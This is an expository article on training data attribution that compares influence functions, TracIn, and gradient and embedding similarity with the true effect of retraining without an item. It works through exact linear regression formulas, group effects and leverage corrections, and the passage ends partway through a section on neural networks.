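# How well embedding distance and influence scores match the effect of retraining without a training item

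## What retraining measures and what the proxies compute

Training data attribution connects a model's prediction to particular items in its training data. For example, a bank might train a model on the records of past borrowers, each labeled by whether the borrower repaid, and use it to refuse a new applicant, who then asks which records the refusal rested on. One way to find out is to remove a record, retrain the model from scratch and see how the prediction for the applicant changes. Doing this for each of 50,000 records would take 50,000 more training runs, so people usually compute a quicker score from the model they already have. That score explains the refusal only to the extent that it agrees with retraining. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a loan model to illustrate the risk that an inaccurate score could lead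 someone to call an unfair model fair, or a fair one unfair.

The applicant's record is the *query*, meaning the input whose prediction needs explaining. A score that stands in for retraining is a *proxy*.

### The deletion effect and the relabelling effect

Let $D$ be a training set of $n$ items, where item $i$ is a pair $z_i=(x_i,y_i)$ of an input and a label. Training on $D$ produces parameters $\theta(D)$, the numbers that fix the model's behaviour. Let $m_q(\theta)$ be whatever one wants to measure on the query $q$. It could be the predicted probability of default, or the loss, which is a number that grows as the model's output fits a given answer less well. With $D_{-i}$ for the training set without item $i$, the *deletion effect* of item $i$ is

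$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[m_q(\theta(D_{-i}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[m_q(\theta(D))\big].$$

If the model predicts a 58 percent probability of default for the applicant when trained with a certain record, and 57 percent when retrained without it, the deletion effect of that record is minus one percentage point.

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over training runs. A neural network usually starts from random parameters and goes through its data in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. This variation is called *seed noise*. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, write the definition for a single run and add that the average is needed when training is random. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treat the effect as a random quantity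 with a mean and a variance. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, compare the whole distribution of models that training can produce with and without the item. The difference between averages is one of several ways to make this comparison. Another is the change in variance, which can be large even for an item that barely changes the average.

Papers use different sign conventions for this effect. Here $\Delta_i$ is the value of $m_q$ after training without the item minus its value after training with it, so when $m_q$ is the loss, a positive $\Delta_i$ means the item was helping the model fit the query. Mlodozeniec and colleagues subtract in the opposite order.

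The *relabelling effect* keeps the item and changes its label from $y_i$ to some other label $y'$:

$$R_i(y') = \mathbb{E}\big[m_q(\theta(D_{i\to y'}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[m_q(\theta(D))\big].$$

Retraining after deleting a record tests what would happen if the bank had never had it, while retraining after relabelling tests what would happen if the same borrower were recorded as having repaid instead of defaulted. Relabelling is the natural test when someone doubts the labels. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) study it in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* because human prejudice may have shaped the labels in old data.

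Measuring the deletion effect of each of $n$ items takes $n+1$ trainings, one on the full data and one for each omission. Because results vary with the random seed, each training must be repeated enough times to give a stable average. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that anyone who stores all the models can handle a further query with $n$ predictions and no new training. For linear regression, a short formula gives the deletion effect exactly, but neural networks have no such formula.

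### Four proxies

*Embedding similarity* is the simplest. An embedding $\phi(x)$ is a list of numbers that represents an input, and the proxy measures how close the item's list is to the query's. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, set out three usual forms:

$$-\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(x_q)\|^2, \qquad \phi(x_i)^\top\phi(x_q), \qquad \frac{\phi(x_i)^\top\phi(x_q)}{\|\phi(x_i)\|\,\|\phi(x_q)\|}.$$

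The first is negative squared distance, so a higher score means a closer item. The second is the dot product, which grows with both the length of the vectors and their alignment. The third is the cosine, which depends only on alignment. The embedding can be the raw input, the last hidden layer (the values just before the network's output) or all the hidden layers together. None of the forms contains the label $y_i$, so two past borrowers with identical files get the same score even if one repaid and the other defaulted, although those two records would push the applicant's prediction in opposite directions.

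*Gradient similarity* brings the label in. The gradient $g_i(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta)$ lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss on item $i$ would change if that parameter rose slightly. A training step on item $i$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\, g_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and to a first approximation this changes the loss on the query by $-\eta\, g_i^\top g_q$. The proxy is the dot product

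$$g_i(\theta)^\top g_q(\theta),$$

or the cosine of the two gradients, which discards their lengths. A positive value means that one more small step on the item would lower the query's loss. Computing $g_q$ requires a label for the query too. Nobody yet knows whether the applicant would have repaid, so one uses the label that the model predicted, as Hanawa and colleagues do.

A single gradient comparison takes the model at one moment, usually the end of training. *TracIn*, the method of Garima and colleagues, adds up such comparisons over the course of training. In its ideal form it is the total fall in the query's loss over all the steps that used item $i$. If each step uses one item, these totals have a tidy property: summed over the whole training set, they equal the query's loss at the start of training minus its loss at the end. Following every step is impractical, so the working version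 uses saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, with parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\; g_i(\theta_k)^\top g_q(\theta_k).$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that this avoids inverting any matrix, but that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

TracIn also has a different aim, which is to divide up what happened during training, whereas the deletion effect concerns a training run that never took place. Garima and colleagues illustrate this with duplicates. If the bank holds two copies of a record, deleting one probably changes nothing because the other remains, even though the two together may have shaped the prediction. They regard this as a weakness of deletion as a measure, but a deletion effect near zero is still the correct answer for someone who wants to know what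 one deletion would do.

The *influence function* is the only one of the four that starts from deletion. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took it over from statistics, and Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, go through the derivation line by line. Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss. At that minimum the gradients of all $n$ items add up to zero. Now give item $i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The gradients no longer balance, and the minimum moves to a nearby point where they do. How far it moves depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. To first order the balance condition is

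$$H\,(\text{shift}) + \varepsilon\, g_i = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{shift} = -\varepsilon\, H^{-1} g_i.$$

Each item has weight $1/n$ in the average, so deleting one amounts to setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$. Multiplying the shift by the query's gradient turns a change in parameters into a change in the query's loss:

$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\; g_q^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

Without $H^{-1}$, this is gradient similarity up to the constant $1/n$. Mucsányi and colleagues explain that the inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the loss is flat. Moving the parameters along a flat direction barely raises the loss on the other items, so removing one item can shift the parameters further in that direction. Where the loss curves steeply, the remaining data keep the parameters nearly where they were.

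Koh and Liang extend the formula to changed labels. If $g_i'$ is the item's gradient under the new label, then $R_i \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, g_q^\top H^{-1}(g_i'-g_i)$, which amounts to deleting the item and adding it back with the new label. For logistic regression, they show that the original formula is a product of factors that include whether $i$ and $q$ have the same label, how badly the model fits $i$, and the dot product of the two inputs weighted by the inverse Hessian.

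The proxies differ in the information they need and in how much computing they take.

| Proxy | Inputs | Labels | Model state | Training history | Computing, in place of $n$ retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | yes | no | only if the embedding comes from the model | no | one pass through the network per item, then a nearest-neighbour search |
| Gradient similarity | yes | yes | one checkpoint | no | one gradient per item, roughly one training pass over the data |
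| TracIn | yes | yes | several checkpoints | yes, including step sizes | the cost of gradient similarity times the number of checkpoints |
| Influence function | yes | yes | final model and its curvature | no, but it assumes that training reached a minimum | one gradient per item, plus a calculation with the Hessian for each query |

For a model with $p$ parameters, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations, and with a million parameters $p^3$ is already $10^{18}$. Koh and Liang avoid forming the full matrix by approximating the product $H^{-1}g_q$ directly, once for each query, and reusing it for all the training items. Even with approximations, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, needed about an hour on 16 graphics processors to score 100,000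 documents against one prompt, for a language model with about a billion parameters. Training such a model 100,000 times would take far more computation.

A proxy is worth using only when retraining would take longer, and for small models retraining can be faster than computing influence scores. On a small dataset of student records, Kim and colleagues timed four implementations of influence functions, which took between just under one hour and about 70 hours per query. Training their network once took about a third of a second. They considered at most 197 records for any query, so retraining separately for each one would take about a minute.

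Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that much of the disagreement among proxies comes from measuring different kinds of influence rather than from approximation error. Any measure of influence, they argue, depends on which behaviour is measured, how the data is changed, and what training follows the change. Deletion followed by retraining is one combination. Gradient similarity belongs to another, in which the item gets extra weight for a single step. They also find a combination for which the dot product of two embeddings is exactly right, up to a constant. In that case, the embedding is held fixed and training takes one step that raises the model's output on the training item, whatever its label. This differs from deleting the item and retraining, so a proxy can be exact for one combination and still estimate the deletion effect poorly.

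### Pearson and Spearman correlation

To check a proxy, researchers retrain without certain items and compare the measured effects with the scores. Nguyen and colleagues report that the comparison usually takes the form of a Pearson or a Spearman correlation, over a small number of pairs of item and query because each pair needs retraining. For scores $s_i$ and effects $\Delta_i$, with averages $\bar s$ and $\bar\Delta$, the Pearson correlation is

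$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(\Delta_i-\bar\Delta)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\Delta_i-\bar\Delta)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Multiplying every score by ten or adding five to each does not change it. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the numbers, so it depends only on their order. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is a Spearman correlation over random training subsets instead of single items.

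Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 50 percent, and the model predicts 58 percent for the applicant. Deleting five past records one at a time, and retraining each time, lowers that figure by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 6 percentage points. One proxy scores the same records 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is correct, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but the Pearson correlation is only about 0.74 because the scores don't show that the fifth record matters fifteen times as much as the fourth. A second proxy predicts falls of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 60 points. Both correlations are then 1, but every prediction is ten times too large. The second proxy predicts that deleting the fifth record would bring the applicant far below the 50 percent threshold, but retraining without that record gives 52 percent, and the bank still refuses.

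The two measures also differ in how the location of errors affects them. In a large training set, most records have almost no effect on a given query, and Spearman correlation gives ranking errors among those thousands of records the same weight as errors at the top. A few extreme items can dominate Pearson correlation, so it may be high even if the scores are worthless for everything else. An explanation includes only a handful of records, so neither correlation is enough to determine whether the proxy identified the right ones.

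Often a user needs only the ranking of training items by influence, not the size of each item's effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd draw this distinction and give data cleaning as a use for rankings, in which a person inspects the records at the top of the list.

### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* based on training data does depend on it. Such an explanation is a small set $S$ of training items whose removal, followed by retraining, changes the prediction. If $c_q(\theta)$ is the class that the model assigns to the query, the condition is

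$$c_q(\theta(D_{-S})) \neq c_q(\theta(D)),$$

and there is a matching version in which the items in $S$ stay and get new labels. Kim and colleagues use the second version. They set a limit on how many labels may change, retrain, and call the altered training set a counterfactual dataset if the query's prediction comes out differently.

In most writing on explainable AI, the phrase has another meaning. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) gives the common definition, which is the smallest set of input features that changes the prediction when modified. For example, the refused applicant might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been somewhat higher. The training-data version keeps the applicant's details fixed and changes the model instead, so the explanation is that the bank would have approved the loan if these seven past borrowers had not been in the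 data. An applicant can act on the first kind of explanation by earning more. The second gives them grounds for a complaint if the seven records turn out to be wrong, and Nguyen and colleagues mention contesting decisions in this way as one use of attribution.

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) presents the training item nearest to the query that has a different label, and calls it a counterfactual. This is easy to confuse with a counterfactual about the training data. The item is a real past borrower, but the method doesn't retrain the model without that borrower, so it doesn't show what the model would then have predicted.

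Unlike a ranking, the training-data version requires the prediction to cross a threshold. In the loan example, the probability must fall by at least eight points, and deleting all five records would lower it by about seven if their effects added up. They may not, because a group of related items often has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note. Duplicates are the clearest case, since deleting one copy has little effect while the other remains. A proxy that scores items one by one must therefore get each item's effect size right, and its scores must also add up to the group's effect. Close to the threshold, seed noise alone may also change the decision when the model is retrained on unchanged data.

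Testing every possible set is infeasible. Kim and colleagues calculate that there are about $2.7\times10^{33}$ ways to choose ten labels to change out of 10,000. A practical alternative is to use a proxy to choose candidates, then retrain to see whether the prediction changes. The result depends on the query as well as the proxy. Even a mediocre ranking may turn up a record that changes the decision for an applicant at 50.1 percent. For an applicant at 95 percent, there may be no small set that does so, however good the ranking.

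## Linear regression: the factors each proxy leaves out

For linear regression, a formula gives the result of retraining, so one can compare each proxy with the exact answer and see where it goes wrong. There is no seed noise either, because the same data always produce the same model. Let each input $x_i$ be a list of $p$ numbers, and let the model predict $x_i^\top\theta$. Least squares chooses the parameters that minimise the sum of squared gaps between labels and predictions. If the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the inputs and a vector $y$ holds the labels, those parameters are

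$$\hat\theta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

provided that $X^\top X$ has an inverse. The quantity $m_q$ is the prediction on the query, $x_q^\top\hat\theta$.

### Exact formulas for relabelling and deletion

Relabelling is the easier case. Multiplying out the prediction shows that it is a weighted sum of the training labels, in which label $y_i$ has the weight $x_q^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$. The weights depend only on the inputs, so a new label leaves them unchanged, and the relabelling effect is the weight times the change in the label:

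$$R_i(y') = x_q^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,(y'-y_i).$$

Kim and colleagues use these weights, as a linear stand-in for a neural network, to help choose which labels to flip.

When the query is the training item itself, the weight becomes the item's *leverage*, $h_i=x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$. Raising the item's label by one raises its fitted value by $h_i$. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and sums to $p$ over all $n$ items, so its average is $p/n$.

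Deleting item $i$ has the same effect on the fitted model as keeping it and lowering its label by $u_i$, the original label minus the prediction of the model trained without the item. With the lowered label, the item lies exactly on that model's fit. Since no linear model fits the other items better, least squares on all $n$ items returns the model trained without the item.

The leverage makes it possible to find $u_i$ without retraining. Let $e_i$ be the *residual*, the item's label minus the fitted value of the model trained on everything. Lowering the label by $u_i$ lowers the fitted value at the item by $h_iu_i$. It also takes that value from $y_i-e_i$ to $y_i-u_i$, a fall of $u_i-e_i$. Setting the two equal gives $u_i=e_i/(1-h_i)$, and so

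$$\Delta_i=-\underbrace{x_q^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i}_{\text{geometry}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{e_i}_{\text{residual}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\frac{1}{1-h_i}}_{\text{leverage correction}}.$$

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that the corresponding formula for the parameters has been standard in statistics since the 1970s.

### Geometry, residual and leverage

The geometry factor measures how similar the item is to the query, relative to how the data spread out. Suppose there are two features whose squares sum to 100 and 4 over the training set, and whose products sum to zero. The query is at (1, 1). An item at (3, 0) has a dot product of 3 with the query, and an item at (0, 1) has a dot product of 1. Dividing by each feature's sum of squares gives 0.03 and 0.25. With equal residuals and before any leverage correction, the second item therefore matters about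 eight times as much, because few other items constrain the model in its direction.

The leverage correction turns the residual into the error the model would have made on the item without training on it. An item with high leverage pulls the fit toward itself, so its residual can be small even when a model fit to the other items would have made a quite different prediction.

A large residual or high leverage alone does not make an item influential. Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, draw a point far above the line but near the average input, which shifts the intercept but not the slope. They also draw a point so far from the others that it almost entirely determines the slope. The lecture notes *Unusual and Influential Data* add a point that is just as remote but in line with the rest, and deleting it changes nothing. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation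 in Linear Regression*, therefore built a measure of influence on the parameters that combines information about the residuals and the variance of the predictions.

Embedding similarity keeps only a rough version of the geometry. The dot product $x_q^\top x_i$ is proportional to the true factor if the features are uncorrelated and equally spread out, and otherwise it can be far off. Gradient similarity adds the residual. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for item $i$ is $-e_ix_i$. On the query side one can use the gradient of the prediction, which is $x_q$, since the query's loss has a gradient of zero if its label is the model's own prediction. The product is $-e_i\,x_q^\top x_i$. The influence function puts $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ in the middle and so gets the geometry right:

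$$-\,x_q^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\;e_i.$$

None of the proxies includes the leverage correction. The influence function lacks it because it measures the effect of slightly reducing an item's weight and extrapolates linearly to full removal. As the item loses weight, the fit depends on it less and its residual grows, so the last part of the removal changes the prediction more than the first. Hu and colleagues say that earlier researchers had overlooked this and treated the influence function as accurate for linear models.

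Koh and Liang show what the other two factors contribute, using logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appears to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, because pixel values, and therefore their dot products, are never negative. The full influence function marks many of those 7s as harmful. Without the factor for how badly the model fits an item, many images that should score near zero get high scores. Koh and Liang compared these results with the full influence function, so their test could not reveal an error from leverage.

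### Three points worked in full

Suppose we fit the one-parameter model $y=\theta x$ to three training items: A at (1, 2), B at (2, 2) and C at (3, 4). The query is at $x=1$. Here $X^\top X=1+4+9=14$ and $X^\top y=2+4+12=18$, so $\hat\theta=18/14$ and the prediction is 1.286.

For C, the fitted value is 3.857, which leaves a residual of 0.143, and the leverage is $9/14=0.643$. The geometry factor is $3/14=0.214$, so the deletion effect is $-0.214\times0.143/0.357=-0.086$. Retraining on A and B alone confirms this, giving $\theta=6/5=1.2$, which is 0.086 lower. The retrained model predicts 3.6 at C, an error of 0.4, which is nearly three times the original residual. The same steps give the table's rows for A and B. The last column is the relabelling effect of raising the label by one.

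| Item | Distance from query | Residual | Leverage | Influence function | Deletion effect | Relabelling effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.714 | 0.071 | −0.051 | −0.055 | +0.071 |
| B | 1 | −0.571 | 0.286 | +0.082 | +0.114 | +0.143 |
| C | 2 | +0.143 | 0.643 | −0.031 | −0.086 | +0.214 |

Item A has exactly the same input as the query, but deleting it has the smallest effect. Ranking the items by the size of their deletion effect gives B, C, A, while ranking them by nearness to the query gives A, B, C. The Spearman correlation between these rankings is −0.5. The dot product gives a third order, C, B, A, and cosine similarity is 1 for all three items, so it does not distinguish them.

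The influence function gets every sign right and ranks B first, but it swaps A and C, so its Spearman correlation is 0.5. It recovers 93 percent of A's effect but only 36 percent of C's. Gradient similarity gives the same order as the influence function because the model has only one parameter, so the curvature is a single number that scales every score by the same factor.

The missing correction distorts the ranking because it shrinks the scores of high-leverage items by the largest proportion. If all items had the same leverage, every score would shrink by the same proportion and the ranking would not change. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the influence function gives its top score to one point, but deleting another point, the one with the highest leverage, changes the prediction more. They also prove that when two items differ in leverage, there are labels and a query for which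 the influence function gives the top score to the wrong item.

Relabelling ranks the items differently again, with C first, then B, then A, because its effect doesn't depend on the residual. C lies close to the fitted line, so deleting it would change the prediction little, but changing its label would change the prediction a lot. Someone who suspects a wrong label should therefore look at different items from someone who wants to know the effect of deleting a record. In least squares, the influence function is exact for relabelling because changing a label doesn't change the Hessian. It is inexact for deletion because it uses the Hessian from before the item was removed.

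### Redundant items and effects that do not add up

Duplicating B gives a dataset of A, C and two copies of B, and the prediction on the query becomes $22/18=1.222$. Deleting one copy raises it by 0.063. Deleting both raises it by 0.178, well above the 0.127 obtained by adding the effects of the two single deletions. A method that scores items one at a time will rate each copy as less important than B was on its own, even though the two copies together matter more.

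For a set $S$ of items, let $X_S$ hold their inputs and $e_S$ their residuals. The exact group effect has the same shape as the formula for one item:

$$\Delta_S=-\,x_q^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}X_S^\top\,(I-M_S)^{-1}e_S,\qquad M_S=X_S(X^\top X)^{-1}X_S^\top.$$

The diagonal of $M_S$ holds the leverages. Each off-diagonal entry is a cross-leverage, the amount one item's fitted value moves when another item's label rises by one. For the two copies of B, replacing $M_S$ with zero gives the sum of the influence function's scores, 0.099. Keeping only the diagonal gives the sum of the exact single effects, 0.127. Keeping the cross-leverages as well gives the exact effect of removing both copies together, 0.178.

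Hu and colleagues prove that deleting all $c$ copies of an item with leverage $h$ has $c(1-h)/(1-ch)$ times the effect of deleting one. For the copies of B, with $h=4/18$, this factor is 2.8. It grows without bound as $ch$ approaches 1. They call this amplification and expect it to occur also in clusters of items that are similar but not identical.

They also describe the opposite, cancellation, in which two items each raise the prediction when deleted alone but together raise it less than one of them does alone. This can happen because deleting one item moves the fit, which changes the other's residual and can even reverse its sign. With the original three points, deleting C alone lowers the prediction by 0.086. After B is deleted, A and C give a slope of 1.4, and deleting C then raises the prediction from 1.4 to 2. Deleting B and C raises the prediction more than deleting any other pair,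 but someone choosing items by their individual effects would not pick C.

An adaptive search gets this right by deleting the item with the largest effect, refitting, recalculating the effects of the remaining items, and repeating. In the example, it selects B and then C. Hu and colleagues tested it on real data with a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network. At every set size they tried, it found more influential sets on average than choosing the top items from one fixed list. It still fails when the best set does not contain the most influential single item, because its first choice always stays in the set.

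*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison between methods for checking whether deleting under one percent of a dataset could reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. It cites a microcredit trial with over 16,500 households in which dropping 15 gives a statistically significant result of the opposite sign. Methods that add up the effects of dropping single data points missed some reversals, even with one input variable and an intercept. The adaptive search, using exact single effects, was the only method that passed all the tests. For a counterfactual explanation, this means that if deleting the top of a fixed list doesn't flip the prediction, that is weak evidence that no small set would flip it.

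Adding up influence scores works better in practice than these constructions suggest. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed groups of 0.25 to 25 percent of the training items from five datasets and retrained logistic regressions. They chose groups meant to be hard cases, such as clusters of similar items. The summed scores usually understated the effect of retraining without the group, often by a lot, but their Spearman correlation with it was between 0.89 and 0.99. Koh and colleagues proved that this agreement need not hold in general, and did not explain why it held so widely.

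### Correcting for leverage when parameters are many

How much the missing correction matters depends partly on the leverages. With 50,000 items and 10 parameters, the average leverage is 0.0002, and the correction hardly matters. It matters more in models with about as many parameters as training items. *Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) studies regularised models of this kind, where a penalty on large parameters keeps the solution unique. It proves that the influence function approaches $(1-h_i)$ times the true deletion effect as the dataset and the number of parameters grow together, where $h_i$ is now a generalised leverage that takes the penalty into account. The proof assumes a smooth convex loss and normally distributed inputs.

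In their simulations, logistic regressions had twice as many parameters as training items. With a weak penalty, the average leverage works out at about 0.69, so a typical influence score is under a third of the true effect. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of item pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau was 0.88 for the influence function, so about 6 percent of pairs were in the wrong order, and 0.99 or higher after the correction. With a strong penalty, the average leverage fell to about 0.05 and both rankings matched the true order exactly.

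Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, extend the correction to groups. For logistic regression, they divide each item's influence score by $1-h_i$, where

$$h_i=\hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\;x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i,$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability, and $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. The method then adds up the results over the group. It uses the same inverse Hessian for all items, so it needs little extra computation. The tests covered image, text and audio classification, using logistic regressions trained on fixed embeddings and removing between 0.1 and 5 percent of the items. One dataset had 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish with 2,048 features each. The rescaled scores mostly matched retraining closely where the ordinary scores did not. Another test added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training set, and the ordinary score greatly understated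 how much removing the copy would change the prediction for that image.

These results also explain why Koh and colleagues found high correlations. If most items have similar leverage, the ordinary scores are too small by a similar proportion and still rank groups well. But on a dataset of cats and dogs, groups chosen in different ways needed different corrections, and the ordinary scores ranked them in the wrong order.

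The rescaled method is still a sum, so it has the same problem with redundant items. For the two copies of B, it gives 0.127 instead of 0.178. The accuracy theorem in *Rescaled Influence Functions* assumes that different items have nearly unrelated gradients and Hessians, which is false for duplicates. It also assumes that no single item dominates the curvature in any direction. For normally distributed inputs, an informal calculation shows that the method stays close to the Newton step, which takes more computation, as long as the number of deleted items is far below $n/\sqrt p$. With 10,000 items and 2,500 parameters, that means far fewer than 200.

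A *Newton step* drops the additivity. Starting from the full model, it approximates the loss on the remaining items by a quadratic function and jumps to the bottom of it:

$$\hat\theta_{-S}\approx\hat\theta+H_{-S}^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}g_i,$$

where $H_{-S}$ is the Hessian of the summed loss on the items that remain. The influence function differs only in using the Hessian of the full data. In least squares the loss is already quadratic, so the jump lands exactly on the retrained model, and for the two copies of B it gives 0.178. The price is a new matrix inversion for every set that one wants to test.

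For other losses, the curvature changes between the old parameters and the new ones, and the step's error depends on the size of that change. Koh and colleagues' bound on this error grows with the square of the number of deleted items and with the rate at which the Hessian changes. It is inversely proportional to the cube of the smallest curvature, including the penalty. Such bounds require the curvature to stay above some fixed positive value everywhere. Logistic regression without a penalty does not meet this requirement, because its curvature approaches zero as the parameters grow, and the penalties people use are usually too small to make the bound informative.

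Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, replace that condition with a local one. The loss on the remaining items must curve sufficiently near the point where the step lands, and its Hessian must change slowly along the way. If the loss is also convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys, the retrained model lies close to that point. For logistic regression with normally distributed inputs, and with both $p$ and the number of deleted items $k$ far below $\sqrt n$, they work out how the average error in the parameters grows. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the Newton step is off by $kp/n^2$, while the influence function differs from the Newton step by

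$$\frac{k^{3/2}p^{1/2}+k^{1/2}p^{3/2}}{n^2}.$$

For a single deletion, the influence function's error is thus larger by a factor of about $\sqrt p$, which is ten for a model with 100 parameters. Both errors shrink quickly as the dataset grows. For large random groups, the rescaled influence function must also be multiplied by $n/(n-k)$, because removing a random part of the data reduces the curvature of the loss by roughly that factor. With this correction, it is about as accurate as the Newton step on average.

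Statisticians use the same step to approximate leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates a model's error on new data by predicting each item from a model trained on the others. The step requires a smooth loss and a smooth penalty. Some common penalties, such as the lasso, have a kink at zero that removes some features from the model. The usual workaround assumes that deleting an item leaves the same features in the model, which is often false. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out*, prove that restricting the model to the same features changes the estimated error by at most a constant times $\log^{3/2}(n)/\sqrt n$ on average. That is small enough for estimating a model's overall error. But an explanation depends on particular items, and the error on a few of them can be large even when the average over all $n$ is small.

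Convexity is the hardest of these conditions to do without. When the loss has many local minima, the local conditions of Rubinstein and Hopkins still guarantee a minimum near the point the Newton step reaches, but training from scratch may converge to a different one.

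## Neural networks: why a local estimate differs from a retrained model

A neural network's loss usually has many minima, but the influence function uses only the gradients and the curvature at the original parameters. Its derivation assumes that the loss has one minimum, that training reaches it, that the Hessian is invertible there, and that deleting an item is a small enough change for linear extrapolation. Neural networks can violate all four assumptions, whereas logistic regression with a penalty meets the first three and often comes close to meeting the fourth.

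### How networks break the assumptions

Many networks have more parameters than training items, so many parameter settings fit the data equally well. Which one training reaches depends on where it starts. A linear model with two parameters shows the problem. It predicts $x^\top\theta$ and has two training items, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1. Gradient descent from $\theta=(0,0)$ reaches $(1,1)$, so the prediction for a query at (0, 1) is 1. Retraining from $(0,0)$ without the second item leaves $\theta_2$ at zero, because the remaining item gives no information about it. The prediction is then 0, so the deletion effect is −1. But the influence function gives 0, because the trained model fits the second item perfectly, so the item's gradient is zero.

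With both items present, this loss has a single minimum. After the deletion, every value of $\theta_2$ fits equally well, so the starting point determines the result. The example also violates the assumption that the change is small. If the second item keeps even one percent of its normal weight, long enough training still fits it exactly. Only complete removal changes the outcome, so extrapolating from small changes in weight cannot predict the effect of removal.

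Training also often stops before it reaches a minimum, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. The gradients of the training items then don't add up to zero, and further training would change the model even if the data stayed the same.

As for the Hessian, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that the loss of a network often has flat directions, which leave the Hessian without an inverse, or directions of negative curvature. The usual repair replaces the Hessian with a *Gauss–Newton matrix* $G$ and adds a small positive number $\lambda$, the *damping*, to the curvature in every direction:

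$$\Delta_i\approx\frac1n\,g_q^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i,\qquad G=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n J_j^\top A_jJ_j.$$

Here $J_j$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on item $j$ with respect to the parameters, and $A_j$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The matrix $G$ omits the curvature of the network itself. $G$ has no negative curvature if the loss is convex in the outputs, as it is for squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

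Damping mostly affects the flat directions, where deleting an item could otherwise move the parameters furthest. With $\lambda=0.001$, a direction with curvature 1 keeps almost the same weight in the inverse, while the weight of a direction with curvature 0.0001 falls from 10,000 to about 909.

### Five differences between retraining and the estimate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each of these problems contributes. They trained a base network on all the data and chose 20 training items at random. For each item, they built a chain of models, from one retrained from scratch without it to the one the influence function predicts, changing one thing at each step. They measured each step by the average difference between the two models' outputs on the training set.

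The *warm-start gap* is the difference between retraining from scratch (a cold start) and continuing from the base network (a warm start), both without the item. If the base network trained for 200 epochs (passes over the data), the warm start adds 100 and the cold start runs for 300. The cold start uses the same initial parameters as the base network and the same data order for the first 200 epochs, which removes some of the seed noise of ordinary retraining.

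Damping causes the *proximity gap*. To first order, adding $\lambda$ to the curvature is equivalent to adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|^2$ to the warm start's loss, where $\tilde\theta$ denotes the base network's parameters. This penalty keeps the new parameters close to $\tilde\theta$.

The *non-convergence gap* comes from stopping training early. Suppose the bank stops when the applicant's predicted probability of default is 58 percent. From that point, 100 more epochs would bring it to 54 percent with the same data, or 53.5 percent without a certain record. The warm start shows a fall of 4.5 points, of which only half a point comes from the deletion. To remove the effect of longer training, Bae and colleagues replace the training loss with one that the base network already minimises.

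The *linearisation error* comes from treating the network's outputs as a linear function of the parameters and the loss as a quadratic function of the outputs. In linear regression with a unique minimum and no damping, it equals the error from omitting the leverage correction.

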